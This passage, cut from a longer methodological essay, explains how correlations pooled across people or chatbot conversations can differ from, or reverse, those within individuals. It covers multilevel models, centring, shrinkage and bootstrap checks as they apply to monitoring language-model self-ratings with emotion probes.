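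The link between fear and avoidance matters for treatment because exposure therapy has patients repeatedly face what they fear, on the assumption that less avoidance will lead to less fear over time. The average correlation within a person is half what the snapshots suggest, and some participants show no relationship. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, notes that a small portion have a negative correlation, so they appear more likely to approach a situation when they are afraid. Fisher and colleagues want researchers to test whether people without the link fail to respond to exposure. Their data aren't enough to tell, because a correlation between fear and avoidance over a month doesn't show what would happen if a therapist changed the avoidance.

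The average of 0.05 in sample 3 includes both people whose good and bad feelings tended to rise together and people for whom one tended to rise as the other fell.

Measurements taken close together in time tend to be similar, which can by itself produce correlations between two measures. Fisher and colleagues therefore predicted each measurement from the previous values of both measures and correlated the prediction errors. This made little difference for the questionnaires. For the heart measures in sample 2, the average within-person correlation fell from −0.35 to −0.18 and its spread from 0.22 to 0.13, so about half of the original correlation came from slower changes in the two measures.

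### Links that reverse

None of the nine averages meaningfully changes sign between the two directions, but many do in a much larger study of the brain. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of 4,423 children and adolescents doing a stop-signal task. On each of 360 trials, an arrow appears and the participant has to press a button for its direction, unless a stop signal follows. The signal follows on 60 trials, and the participant then has to hold back the press.

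Researchers can't directly measure how long it takes to stop an action, because a successful stop leaves no response to time. Mistry and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate this time for each stop trial. They also used the model to estimate how likely a participant was to be waiting deliberately in case a stop signal came, and how long that wait was. They then related these estimates to activity in 14 brain networks, first by correlating averages across participants and then by comparing trials within each participant.

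| Measure | Across participants | Within participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to stop | negative in most networks | positive in several, including five where the link across participants is clearly negative |
| Length of deliberate waiting | positive in all 14 networks | mostly negative |
| Probability of deliberate waiting | almost no link | negative in some networks, positive in others |

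Participants who stopped quickly had more activity in these regions during successful stops than participants who stopped slowly. But within each participant, activity in several of the same regions tended to be higher on trials where stopping was slower. Someone who inferred from the first result that activity speeds up stopping would expect the opposite trial-to-trial pattern.

The time a participant takes to press the button on ordinary trials is measured without a model, and its link with brain activity also changed sign in several networks. This is evidence that the reversals aren't caused by the model used to infer the other three measures. However, the two analyses use somewhat different brain measures. The analysis across participants uses the difference in activation between successful stops and ordinary trials, while the analysis within participants uses the signal over the course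 of the task. Mistry and colleagues tried three alternative measures for the analysis across participants, but comparing the two analyses is still less direct than analyzing the same grid of data both across and within participants.

The reversals are clear in sign but modest in size. The researchers report the links across participants as correlations and the links within them as Cohen's d, the average of the individual effects divided by their standard deviation, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. For the time needed to stop, d is about 0.15 in the anterior salience network, a set of regions that helps to detect important events. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that about 56% of participants have a positive effect and 44% a negative one. Noise in each participant's estimate pushes these shares towards one half, so the true split may be less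 even. With thousands of participants, an average effect can be well established even when nearly half of them have an effect in the opposite direction.

The longer a run of ordinary trials lasts, the more sensible it is to expect a stop signal. By the model's estimate, 1,936 participants raised their expectation as a run went on, and 2,487 wrongly lowered it. When the sample was split into these two groups, the link between activity and stopping time had opposite signs in half of the networks. In the right frontoparietal network, a positive link in one group cancelled a negative link in the other, so the average over all participants was indistinguishable from zero.

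Mistry and colleagues also found that their main results within participants were recognisable in random subsamples of as few as 25 people. This shows that the average is stable, but not that individuals are alike. Likewise, if a new batch of conversations with a language model gives the same average association as the last, the association may still vary as much as before between individual conversations.

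### Feelings compared with bodies and faces

In five of the six samples that Fisher and colleagues used, the same person gave both ratings in the same survey. Someone in a bad mood may rate everything as worse, which strengthens the correlation. Comparing a model's rating with a probe score is more like comparing what people say they feel with something measured from outside, such as a facial expression or a hormone. Psychologists call this kind of agreement coherence.

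In *Exploring the Strength of Association between the Components of Emotion Syndromes*, Reisenzein (2000) used a computerised quiz to test how strongly the components of surprise are associated. For each participant, Reisenzein compared four measures: how unexpected an outcome was according to an estimate made beforehand, how surprised the person felt, how much their response on a second task slowed down, and their facial expression. Earlier studies had often found weak coherence, possibly because of poor methods, so Reisenzein designed the quiz to remove most of the problems that might have lowered the correlations.

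Estimated unexpectedness, the feeling of surprise, the delay and the facial expression were all positively correlated within individuals, but only the first two were strongly associated. The feeling was more weakly related to the delay and the face. Even raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth, which are all parts of one expression, were only moderately correlated. So when the face and the report disagree, the face may be the poor indicator. Similarly, when a probe of a language model's internal state disagrees with the model's self-report, the probe may be the poor indicator.

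Reisenzein also found that the four components did not agree more closely when the surprise was stronger. If the same were true of language models, it would be a problem for an alarm, which has to work when states are extreme. But a quiz can produce only limited surprise, and the result might be different for grief or terror.

People with mood disorders have, on average, higher levels of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, describe a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the association between mood and cortisol differed greatly between them. They distinguish what is true on average from what is true in general, meaning true of most individuals. Higher average cortisol in people with mood disorders does not establish that most people have more cortisol when their mood is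 worse.

Comparing people can also lead to the opposite error, hiding a link that exists within them. In *Differences in the Between‐Person and Within‐Person Structures of Affect* (2014), 101 younger adults rated their feelings in 100 daily sessions. Positive and negative feelings looked independent when compared across people, even though they were related within individuals. Across the group, how cheerful people were did little to predict how upset they were.

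### How much of the difference is noise?

A correlation from a short series is imprecise, so the estimates for a hundred identical people would all differ. *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* makes this objection to a popular method of drawing a separate network for each patient, with symptoms as points and a line between any two that are statistically related. The networks usually look very different, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that the patients are different.

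In the article's example, everyone has the same true network of five symptoms, with all ten possible lines present. Earlier simulations suggest that with 50 measurements per person, the method finds a true line about half of the time. Two people's estimated networks would then share, on average, only a quarter of the ten lines, because each line has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 of appearing in both. The chance that the two networks match exactly is 0.5¹⁰, or less than 0.1%. If the method found 90% of true lines, the expected overlap would be about 80%, but finding that many would require far more measurements.

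Other evidence for individual differences is open to the same doubt. According to Lundh, Molenaar and Campbell analysed long series of personality ratings from single individuals and found two, three or four factors, depending on the person, instead of the usual five. The structure of personality may really differ between people, but the number of factors found also varies by chance.

The objection can be checked against the fear and avoidance data, where each person has about 130 measurements. After the correction for dependence on earlier values, the individual correlations average 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.21. If everybody had a true correlation of 0.19, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about

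(1 − 0.19²) / √129 = 0.085.

Variances add, so the standard deviation that sampling error does not explain is √(0.21² − 0.085²) = 0.19. Sampling error accounts for about a sixth of the variance in the correlations. This calculation is rough because slider ratings aren't normally distributed and some people skip prompts, but sampling error would have to be more than twice as large to explain the whole spread. In sample 3, with 94 measurements per person, the same calculation leaves a standard deviation of 0.18.

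So these people probably do differ, but the objection still holds for short series. In simulations, *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* found that current studies often lack the power to tell real differences from noise. Comparing networks by eye was among the weaker methods. One of the two best was to fit a single model to everyone's data and examine the estimated standard deviation of the individual effects, but even this could mislead.

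Another objection is that people do differ, but the gap between the levels may be too small to worry about. The title of the study of 101 adults ends with "Are a Matter of Degree", and Adolf and Fried cite it in support of their continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes. Some participants' feelings were organised much as the comparison across people would suggest and others' were not, and well-being and stress predicted how far a person diverged. This fits the argument by Voelkle and colleagues that researchers should look for why the levels differ. But the study still concludes that the two structures "are not equivalent". A difference of degree can also be large. In sample 1, the correlation between depressed mood and worry is 0.71 in one direction and 0.40 in the other.

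### From people to conversations

The standard deviation of about 0.2 comes from people with different bodies and histories, who may not even mean the same thing by "afraid". Conversations that share a language model's weights but little else could differ from one another more or less than these people do.

Noise, however, is a far bigger problem in conversations. If the true correlation between probe score and rating were 0.19 in every conversation, correlations observed over ten independent turns would still have a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.085 over 130 measurements. A researcher who took the spread of ten-turn correlations across 100 conversations as sufficient evidence that the true correlations differ would make the mistake that *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* describes.

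Real differences between conversations would be hard to see against this sampling noise. If the true correlations varied by 0.19, as they seem to for fear and avoidance, the observed standard deviation would rise only from 0.32 to √(0.32² + 0.19²) = 0.37. With 100 conversations, the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain by 0.02 to 0.03. A researcher could just about detect that the conversations differ, but could not tell which ones have the weak or reversed link, which is more important for monitoring.

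Rerunning one scripted conversation with a language model would measure the noise directly, whereas researchers studying people have to estimate it with a formula. Taking each rating in a separate copy of the conversation also avoids a weakness of diary studies, in which a person who has moved the same slider a hundred times may answer partly from habit.

A correlation needs variation in both measures, but some measures in both fields hardly vary. In the study of 101 adults, five of the negative feelings varied so little from day to day that the researchers excluded them from the analysis. People in reasonably good health may go 100 days without much shame or fear. Most conversations with a chat assistant are similarly uneventful. A developer could correlate ratings with probe scores over thousands of them and still have very little evidence about distress, because the model was rarely in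 a state that the probe would score as distressed.

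## Multilevel models: separating the levels in data from many conversations

Ten turns give a very imprecise estimate of the association within one conversation, but a researcher with hundreds of conversations can analyse them together while still accounting for which conversation each turn came from. The usual method is a multilevel model, a regression for data that come in groups. Its several versions can give quite different slopes for the same data. In the equations below, r_it is the rating and x_it is the probe score at turn t of conversation i.

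### One slope for all turns

The simplest regression fits a single line to all turns of all conversations:

r_it = a + b · x_it + e_it,

where a is the height of the line, b its slope and e_it the part of the rating that the line misses. The slope is the expected difference in rating between two turns whose probe scores differ by one point, whichever conversations they come from. In the twelve-turn table of invented conversations, it is 54 / 87 = 0.62.

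Calculated separately at each level, the slope is −6 / 15 = −0.40 within the conversations and 60 / 72 = 0.83 between their averages. The 0.62 is a mixture of the two, weighted by how much the probe score varies at each level. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013), in *Elliptical Insights*, point out that the pooled slope always lies between the other two. (This is not true of the pooled correlation.)

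Researchers who know that their turns are not independent often keep this regression and correct only its standard errors. Sanders and Konold (2023), in *X Matters Too*, simulated grouped data 500 times under each of many conditions and compared regressions with and without this correction. The correction made the standard errors more accurate, but the slope was the same mixture as before.

### Why a random intercept is not enough

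The next step is to let each conversation have its own height:

r_it = a + u_i + b · x_it + e_it.

Here u_i is the amount by which conversation i lies above or below the common line. It is called a random intercept because the regression treats the u_i as random draws from a bell curve around zero, with variance s_u². The residuals e_it have variance s_e².

Although every conversation now has its own line, b can differ from the slope within conversations. In the twelve-turn table, that slope is −0.40, but fitting this model by maximum likelihood gives b = −0.33. They differ because the model assumes that the u_i are unrelated to the probe scores. If that were true, a conversation with a higher average probe score would have a higher average rating only because of b, so the differences between conversations would also be evidence about b. The regression therefore combines the evidence from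 within and between conversations, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

Let b_W be the slope within conversations and b_B the slope between their averages. Let S_W and S_B be the within and between parts of the sum of squares of x, and T the number of turns, the same in every conversation. The estimate of b_W then has a sampling variance of s_e² / S_W, and the estimate of b_B has a sampling variance of (s_e² + T s_u²) / S_B. Weighting each slope by the inverse of its variance gives

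b = (S_W b_W + q S_B b_B) / (S_W + q S_B), where q = s_e² / (s_e² + T s_u²).

If the conversations do not differ in height, s_u² is zero, q is 1 and b is the pooled slope again. As the conversations get longer or differ more in height, q approaches 0 and b approaches b_W.

Suppose that 70% of the variation in the probe score lies between conversations, that s_u² equals s_e², and that each conversation has ten turns. Then q is 1/11, and the slope within conversations gets 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/11), or about 83%, of the weight. If the rating does not vary with the probe score within conversations (b_W = 0) but b_B = 0.8, the regression still gives a slope of 0.14. The table shows the same calculation for conversations of other lengths.

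| Turns per conversation | Weight on the within slope | Slope found when b_W = 0 and b_B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 72% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.02 |

Many real conversations are short. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 98,007 conversations between people and chatbots. On average, each contained five pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's reply.

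Even a slope as small as 0.14 could easily pass a significance test. With 100 conversations of ten turns, a probe score with a variance of 1 and s_e² = s_u² = 1, the slope's standard error is about 0.05. The researcher would report a significant association, after apparently accounting for the differences between conversations, even though the rating does not follow the probe score within any of them.

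### Centring each conversation

The remedy is to split the probe score into the conversation's average, x̄_i, and the deviation from that average at each turn:

r_it = a + b_W · (x_it − x̄_i) + b_B · x̄_i + u_i + e_it.

Subtracting each conversation's own average is called centring. The deviations in a conversation add up to zero, so they contain no information about which conversation has the higher average, and each part of x gets its own slope. In the twelve-turn table, the rating is expected to fall by 0.40 when the probe score rises by one point within a conversation, while a conversation whose average probe score is one point higher than another's is expected to have an average rating 0.83 higher.

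The economist Yair Mundlak proposed an equivalent version in 1978, which leaves the probe score as it is and adds the average as a second predictor:

r_it = a + b_W · x_it + c · x̄_i + u_i + e_it.

The slope b_W is the same as before, but the coefficient on the average, c, is now the difference b_B − b_W, which is 1.23 in the table. If two turns have the same probe score but come from conversations whose averages differ by one point, the turn from the conversation with the higher average is expected to have a rating 1.23 points higher. If c is zero, the slopes at the two levels are equal and a random intercept alone would have been adequate, so testing c also tests whether the slopes differ.

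This change of meaning has caused some confusion. Kelley and colleagues called centring by group a dangerous practice, and Bell, Jones and Fairbrother (2017) defended it in a reply, *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering*. *On Ignoring the Random Effects Assumption in Multilevel Models* recommends adding the averages as controls and considers centring mostly unnecessary. The disagreement doesn't affect the slope within conversations, which both versions estimate correctly. To interpret the coefficient on the average, however, a reader has to know which version a study used.

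Readers also need to know which average the researchers subtracted. *Centering Predictor Variables in Cross-Sectional Multilevel Models* (Enders and Tofighi, 2007) illustrates this with invented data on working hours and well-being for fifteen employees in three workgroups. The two measures correlate at −0.86 overall and at −0.99 between the group averages, while the reported correlations imply one of only about −0.5 within the groups. Subtracting the average of all fifteen employees from everyone's hours shifts every point by the same amount, so the slope still mixes differences within groups with differences between them. Only subtracting each group's own average isolates the slope within groups. "We centred the predictors" could mean either method. In psychology journals of the time, Enders and Tofighi found some articles that did not mention centring and others that chose a method by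 checking whether it changed the results. They object to choosing this way because the research question should determine the method.

A third way to get b_W is to estimate a separate, unrestricted intercept for every conversation, which economists call fixed effects. This gives the same slope as centring. But the intercepts absorb everything that stays constant during a conversation, so the regression cannot show how ratings differ between topics.

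### Slopes that differ between conversations

So far every conversation has had the same slope. Adding a random slope removes this restriction:

r_it = a + (b_W + v_i) · (x_it − x̄_i) + b_B · x̄_i + u_i + e_it.

Now b_W is the average slope, and v_i is the difference between conversation i's slope and that average. The new quantity to estimate is s_v, the standard deviation of the v_i. For someone following one conversation, s_v matters as much as the average, because that conversation's slope is b_W + v_i.

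Suppose the average slope is 0.11 and s_v is 0.20 (both numbers are invented). If the slopes follow a bell curve, zero is 0.55 standard deviations below the average, so about 29% of conversations have a negative slope. In these conversations, the rating tends to fall as the probe score rises. About 95% of the slopes lie between −0.28 and 0.50, and only 17% are above 0.30.

A larger study would not reduce the 29%. With 1,000 conversations of ten turns each, the researcher might know the average slope to within about 0.02, but the spread of 0.20 would remain. A report that gives only the average slope and its standard error therefore omits the spread, which is what someone watching the next conversation most needs to know.

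(A monitor has to infer the probe score from the rating, whereas these regressions predict the rating from the probe score. Within a given conversation, the slope has the same sign in both directions, so the 29% carries over. Its size generally differs.)

Leaving out the random slope also makes the average look more certain than it is. If s_e² is 1 and the probe score has a variance of 1 within each conversation, the standard error of b_W will be about 13% too small with ten turns per conversation. With 100 turns, it will be less than half its correct size, because differences between slopes are then the main source of uncertainty.

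The bell curve is also an assumption. In the earlier example of a fixed rule, half of the conversations had a slope of 1 and the other half a slope of 0, so the average and standard deviation were both 0.5. A bell curve with those values would put 16% of the slopes below zero, though none are. A researcher who suspects such groups can add a predictor of the slope, such as whether the user is chatting about personal matters. If the predictor accounts for three quarters of the variance in slopes, a standard deviation of 0.20 would fall to 0.10. Researchers could look for the conditional equivalence that Voelkle and colleagues describe in this way. The predictor has to be something a monitor can observe in a new conversation, such as the topic or the user's tone.

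### Estimating the slope of one conversation

Suppose ten turns of a conversation have a slope of −0.50, while the average over many conversations is 0.11. One could believe the ten turns, which are noisy, or the average, which ignores everything particular to this conversation. As Friendly and colleagues explain, a multilevel model takes a weighted average of the two. For a single slope, with the overall average known precisely, the formula is

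estimate = w · (the conversation's own slope) + (1 − w) · (the average slope), where w = s_v² / (s_v² + s_e² / S_i),

and S_i is the sum of squared deviations of the probe score in that conversation. Because the estimate moves from the conversation's own slope towards the average, statisticians call this shrinkage.

With s_v = 0.20, s_e² = 1 and S_i = 9, which corresponds to ten turns and a variance of 1, w is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.11) = 0.26. The estimate is 0.26 × (−0.50) + 0.74 × 0.11 = −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Before seeing the conversation, the researcher would have put the chance of a negative slope at 29%. After ten turns that seem to show a clear reversal, the chance is only 62%. With 100 turns and the same observed slope, w would be 0.80 and the estimate −0.38, and the researcher could be almost certain of the reversal.

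If the probe score hardly moves in a conversation, S_i is near zero and the conversation's estimated slope is close to the average slope. The data contain almost no evidence about that conversation's own slope, so the estimate is close to the average because that is the best remaining guess, not because the conversation has been shown to be typical.

Friendly and colleagues demonstrate shrinkage with the mathematics scores of 7,185 American students in 160 schools, where each school has its own line relating scores to family background. The schools differ considerably in their average scores but less in their slopes, so the slopes shrink much more than the intercepts. Slopes would probably also shrink more in short conversations, because ten turns give a fairly good estimate of an average but a poor estimate of a slope.

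Counting negative slopes, whether raw or shrunken, gives the wrong share. In the running example with ten turns:

| Slopes counted | Standard deviation | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each conversation | 0.39 | 39% |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.10 | 14% |
| True slopes | 0.20 | 29% |

Sampling noise spreads the separate estimates too widely. The shrunken estimates are the best guess for each individual conversation, but as a group they are too close together. The share of conversations with a reversed slope should therefore be calculated from the estimated average slope and s_v.

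Shrinkage also requires probe scores from the particular conversation. A company that can see only the ratings cannot estimate that conversation's slope, however long it goes on, and has to rely on the average and spread of slopes from earlier research. If the company can read the activations, it has less need for the ratings.

### Keeping or removing the trend

Centring removes differences between conversations, but it leaves in any steady rise or fall during a conversation. Whether to remove that as well depends on the purpose. In this invented conversation, the two choices give opposite answers:

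| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Rating | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the trend left in, the slope is −0.2 and the correlation is −0.32. The probe score falls by an average of 2 points per turn, while the rating rises by 1. Subtracting these two straight lines leaves −1, 2, 0, −2 and 1 for both measures, so the slope and the correlation are now both 1. (Adding the turn number to the regression as a predictor gives the same slope as subtracting the lines first.)

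Both answers are correct. From each turn to the next, the rating moves in the same direction as the probe score, so it helps someone watching for sudden changes. But from the first turn to the last, the rating rises by 6 points while the probe score falls by 6. Someone watching for gradual deterioration would conclude that things were improving, and an alarm set for ratings of 2 or lower would not go off at turns 4 and 5, when the probe score is lowest.

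*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), the October revision of Martorell's study, reports this combination in real data. Over ten turns, the happiness ratings rose on average while the happiness probe scores fell. The association between them was still positive in a regression that adjusted for turn number, though the regression did not centre the probe scores by conversation. The drifting process described earlier shows the opposite pattern, since its correlation of 0.89 disappears when the shared upward trend is removed.

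A researcher who removes the trend has to choose how much of it to remove. Subtracting the average of all conversations at each turn number removes only what the conversations share, such as an effect of opening with a greeting. Fitting a separate line to each conversation also removes that conversation's own rise or fall. If a user becomes steadily more abusive over ten turns and the model's state worsens in step, a regression with separate lines would discard that decline, which is the change a welfare monitor is supposed to detect. The researcher could instead compare the slopes of the lines to see whether the conversations where probe scores fall fastest are also the ones where ratings fall fastest. This association can differ from both the association between averages and the agreement from turn to turn.

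Trends also complicate centring, because a conversation's average describes its general level well only if that level stays steady. In the table above, the average probe score is 7.5 after two turns and 4 after five, so the conversation would have counted as much happier if the user had left after two turns. The psychologists Patrick Curran and Daniel Bauer discussed this problem in 2011 for repeated measurements of people.

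Removing a trend does not make neighbouring turns independent, because a mood may still carry over from one turn to the next. Time-series models of single conversations address this dependence.

### Short conversations and noisy scores

Centring can itself distort results when conversations are short. Biswas and Lin studied how often users scrutinise a chatbot's answer by asking for evidence or disputing it. Users who had scrutinised one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinise the next. When the researchers added a separate intercept for every conversation, which has the same effect as centring, the figure fell to −2.9. So most of the apparent persistence arose because some conversations contained more scrutiny than others throughout.

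But the −2.9 is not reliable either. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so if one is high, the others must be lower on average. In a conversation with five independent values, any two deviations correlate at −1/4, and with ten, still at −1/9. A regression of each value on the previous one is therefore biased downwards. Biswas and Lin found +2.7 points in conversations with at least eight relevant exchanges and +3.9 in those with at least ten. They also applied a correction to the conversations with five or more, doubling the estimate from whole conversations and subtracting the average of the estimates from their first and second halves. The bias is about twice as large in a half, so this roughly cancels it out. The result was +7.6, which they treat with caution because some of the halves are extremely short.

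Randomly shuffling the turns within each conversation provides a check that does not depend on such corrections. It preserves the conversation's averages but removes the original order of the turns. In the real order, users were 24.6 percentage points more likely to dispute an answer after disputing the previous one than after accepting it. In the shuffled conversations, the difference was still 18.3 points, so the order of turns accounts for about 6 points.

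The downward bias arises because the predictor is an earlier value of the outcome. A regression of the rating on the probe score at the same turn avoids it, provided that nothing in the earlier ratings affects later probe scores. Martorell and Bianchi ask for each rating in a separate copy of the conversation, so the ratings themselves can't affect later probe scores. But an unusual phrase in a reply could still affect both the rating at that turn and the probe scores at later turns.

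The turn-to-turn variation left in short averages affects slopes as well as correlations, pulling the estimate of b_B towards b_W. For example, if b_W is 0, b_B is 0.8, turns are independent and only 20% of the variance in the probe score lies between conversations, the estimated b_B would be about 0.57 with ten turns per conversation and 0.34 with three. Asparouhov and Muthén (2018) present a solution by the psychologist Oliver Lüdtke, which treats each conversation's true average as an unobserved quantity and estimates it along with the rest of the model. This is harder to compute with random slopes, because the equation then multiplies two unknowns, the conversation's slope and its true average.

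Even a perfect estimate of the average would not help a live monitor much, because researchers centre each turn on an average over the finished conversation, including turns that have not happened when the monitor has to decide. At turn 3, the monitor can compare the latest rating only with the two earlier ones or with typical values from other conversations. A good b_W from centred data may therefore overstate how well an alarm would work in use.

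Finally, the same measurement can be reliable for comparing conversations but unreliable for tracking changes within one. Suppose the true probe score has a variance of 0.70 between conversations and 0.20 within them, and each reading adds independent noise with a variance of 0.10. Averaging over ten turns reduces the noise variance to 0.01, so about 99% of the variance in the averages comes from the true score. Within conversations, the true score accounts for only 0.20 / 0.30 = 67% of the variance. If the true slope is 0.30 at both levels, the estimated slope will be about 0.30 between conversations but 0.20 within them, purely because of noise in the probe readings. Noise in the rating leaves the expected slope unchanged but weakens the correlation.

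Noise in the probe score can make identical slopes look different. In a conversation where the true score has a variance of only 0.05, a true slope of 0.30 shrinks to 0.10. Where the variance is 0.40, it shrinks only to 0.24. A random-slope model would attribute this difference to the conversations, although the true slope is the same in both. If the slopes are weakest in the conversations where the probe score varies least, noise is a plausible explanation for at least part of s_v.

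## Measurements of language models taken turn by turn

Pooled and within-conversation associations can differ widely in real conversations with chatbots, as a study without probes or self-ratings shows. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The conversations contain 11,639 turns, each a prompt with its reply. A language model labelled every reply as manipulative or not and also marked two other patterns, one of which was giving established terms a new meaning. Schessl calculated 66 metrics for the turns, such as how far the meaning of the text moves from one turn to the next, and tested 113 pairings of a metric with a label.

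### A correlation that almost disappears

Schessl's main example is a metric called Toughness, which accumulates over the conversation. Its correlation with the manipulation label is 0.186 over 11,395 turns. A test that treats those turns as independent gives a t-value of about 20, far above any usual threshold for significance. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages from both series, the correlation fell to 0.024.

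The formula for the total correlation gives a rough estimate of how much comes from differences between conversations. These differences account for 40% of the variance in the label, and 56% and 60% of the variance in two cumulative metrics. If the share for Toughness is also 60%, variation within conversations would contribute √(0.4 × 0.6) × 0.024 = 0.012 to the total. The other 0.174 would come from differences between conversations, which requires the conversation averages of Toughness and the label to correlate at about 0.35. A reviewer could therefore use Toughness to choose which conversations to read, but it would be nearly useless for finding the manipulative replies within a conversation.

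### Resampling whole conversations

Centring changes which association a researcher estimates. Schessl also examined how certain the pooled correlation is, using a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the existing one. Drawing single turns would treat them as independent all over again, so Schessl drew whole conversations:

1. Draw 202 conversations at random from the 202, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
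2. Put all their turns in one list and calculate the pooled correlation.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and count how often the correlation has the opposite sign to the original one.
4. Double that share to get a p-value. (Schessl adds one to the count, so that the p-value is never zero.)

The three invented conversations in the twelve-turn table allow only 27 possible draws. Drawing A, B and C once each gives a correlation of 0.74 again. Drawing A twice and C once gives 0.81, and drawing B twice and C once gives 0.16. In three of the 27 draws, one conversation is drawn all three times and the correlation is negative. The p-value is therefore about 2 × 3/27 = 0.22, whereas a test that treated the twelve turns as independent would give 0.006.

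Suppose there were 300 conversations, 100 each like A, B and C. Nearly every bootstrap sample would give a correlation close to 0.74, leaving little uncertainty about the estimate. Yet within every conversation, the rating would still tend to fall as the probe score rose. As Schessl notes, resampling conversations changes the uncertainty but not the quantity estimated, which remains a mixture of the relationships between and within conversations.

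The bootstrap p-value for Toughness is 0.059. Of the 65 pairings that passed the pooled screening, 35 stayed significant. Schessl also required pairings to pass a correction for persistence from turn to turn, but all 65 passed it, so the 30 that failed did so only on the bootstrap.

The 30 pairings that failed may still reflect real associations, because the stricter procedure can miss some. But in simulations without any true association, the pooled test falsely detected an association in up to 71% of data sets when both series were persistent, compared with at most 6% for the stricter procedure.

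The 300 invented conversations suggest that surviving the bootstrap is weak evidence that a correlation holds within a single conversation. Of the 35 surviving pairings, only 6 kept at least two thirds of their correlation after centring. Another 8 kept between half and two thirds, 19 kept less than half, and 2 changed sign. Schessl did not test whether the centred correlations differ from zero.

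Smoothing a metric can raise its pooled correlation. When Schessl replaced a measure of change in meaning with its running average, weighted towards recent turns, the correlation with the manipulation label rose from 0.048 to 0.093. Both correlations are distinguishable from zero in the bootstrap. But a running average removes some of the change between neighbouring turns and keeps the general level of the conversation, so the increase may have little to do with tracking individual turns more closely.

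### Correlations that arise without a link

Schessl's data also show how easily a correlation within one conversation can arise by chance. The correlation was nominally significant in 1,231 (12%) of the 10,363 combinations of a conversation and a test that had at least ten turns and some variation in both series.

Schessl compared this result with two kinds of scrambled data. Shuffling the labels within each conversation left about 510 significant correlations, close to the 5% expected if turns were independent. But shuffling also breaks up runs of similar labels. Schessl also shifted all the labels along by some number of turns, moving those at the end to the start, which keeps the runs and destroys only the alignment with the metric. Shifting left about 1,004 significant correlations, so around four fifths of those in the original data are what one would expect from unrelated series that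 change slowly.

None of 500 such shifts reached 1,231, so there is some real alignment. But someone who finds a significant correlation in one conversation can't tell whether it is one of the few extra ones.

Another pairing shows that shared drift can produce a correlation. One metric tracks changes in a quantity that Schessl calculated over a window of recent turns. During the first twenty turns, while the window fills up, almost all of these changes are positive, and manipulative replies are rarer (15.5%, compared with 29.6% later). The correlation between the metric and manipulative replies is −0.127 over all turns, but 0.008 once the window is full. This pairing had passed the bootstrap because resampling whole conversations preserves a pattern that occurs at the start of each.

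### Four users, and data from elsewhere

One of the four users supplied 79% of the turns. In an analysis that excluded that user and used a slightly stricter criterion, only 13 of 40 pairings that were significant in the pooled test survived. Eight of the 35 survivors changed sign when Schessl left out one of the users. The model that assigned the labels was given a summary of the whole conversation and its own labels for the preceding turns, so it may have labeled replies in the same conversation too similarly. That would exaggerate the differences between conversations.

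After seeing initial results, Schessl chose to treat undefined values at the start of a conversation as missing. Keeping those values lowers the share of failures from 46% to 36%.

Far fewer pairings failed on public collections of conversations between people. Schessl ran the same procedure on everyday dialogues (DailyDialog), multi-speaker dialogues with sentiment labels (MELD) and telephone calls (Switchboard), using standard metrics such as utterance length. Of the 53 pairings that passed the pooled screening, only one failed. Each collection has at least a thousand conversations, and labels such as "this is a question" hardly persist from one utterance to the next, or even tend to alternate. In transcripts of counselling demonstrations, where two of the three labels persist somewhat, 4 of 21 pairings failed. Resampling whole recordings of these demonstrations instead of single utterances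 typically made the confidence intervals about 1.7 times as wide.

The 46% failure share is therefore specific to Schessl's data. But the low shares elsewhere don't show that the associations hold within conversations, because the share measures only whether a pooled correlation stays significant.

### How much variance is needed to mislead

Differences between conversations can dominate a pooled association even when they account for a fairly small share of the variance. In the data on users who question a chatbot's answers, Biswas and Lin found that about 21% of the variance in scrutiny lies between conversations, or 18% after adjusting for topic, model, length and similar factors. Most of the variation is therefore between exchanges within a conversation, but conversations still differ noticeably. Users scrutinise 29% of answers overall. Among conversations with five or more relevant exchanges,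 they scrutinise at least 71% of answers in the top tenth.

These shares can be used to check the earlier finding that scrutiny of one answer raises the probability of scrutiny of the next by 25.5 percentage points. Consecutive exchanges have the same conversation average, so the correlation between levels is 1 in the formula, and stable differences alone would contribute 18 to 21 points. To reach 25.5, the association within conversations has to be about (0.255 − 0.207) / 0.793 = 0.06, or 0.09 with the adjusted share. This rough calculation agrees with the 7.6 points that Biswas and Lin obtained after correcting for short conversations.

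The fifth of the variance that lies between conversations produces most of the pooled association, because the association within conversations is weak. A researcher who checks only that most of the variance lies within conversations could wrongly conclude that the pooled figure describes the association within them.

### Self-rated sentiment and emotion probes

The correlations between emotion probes and self-rated sentiment in Anthropic's June 2026 system card come from automated interviews. Claude Opus 4.8 interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, with around 40 interviews for each of 41 starting questions, on topics such as whether it values being able to end a conversation. When a question concerned a potentially negative aspect of its situation, Mythos 5 also rated its overall sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive).

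Anthropic read 57 emotion probes after the question, at the token that opens the turn in which the model gives its rating. The strongest rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated".

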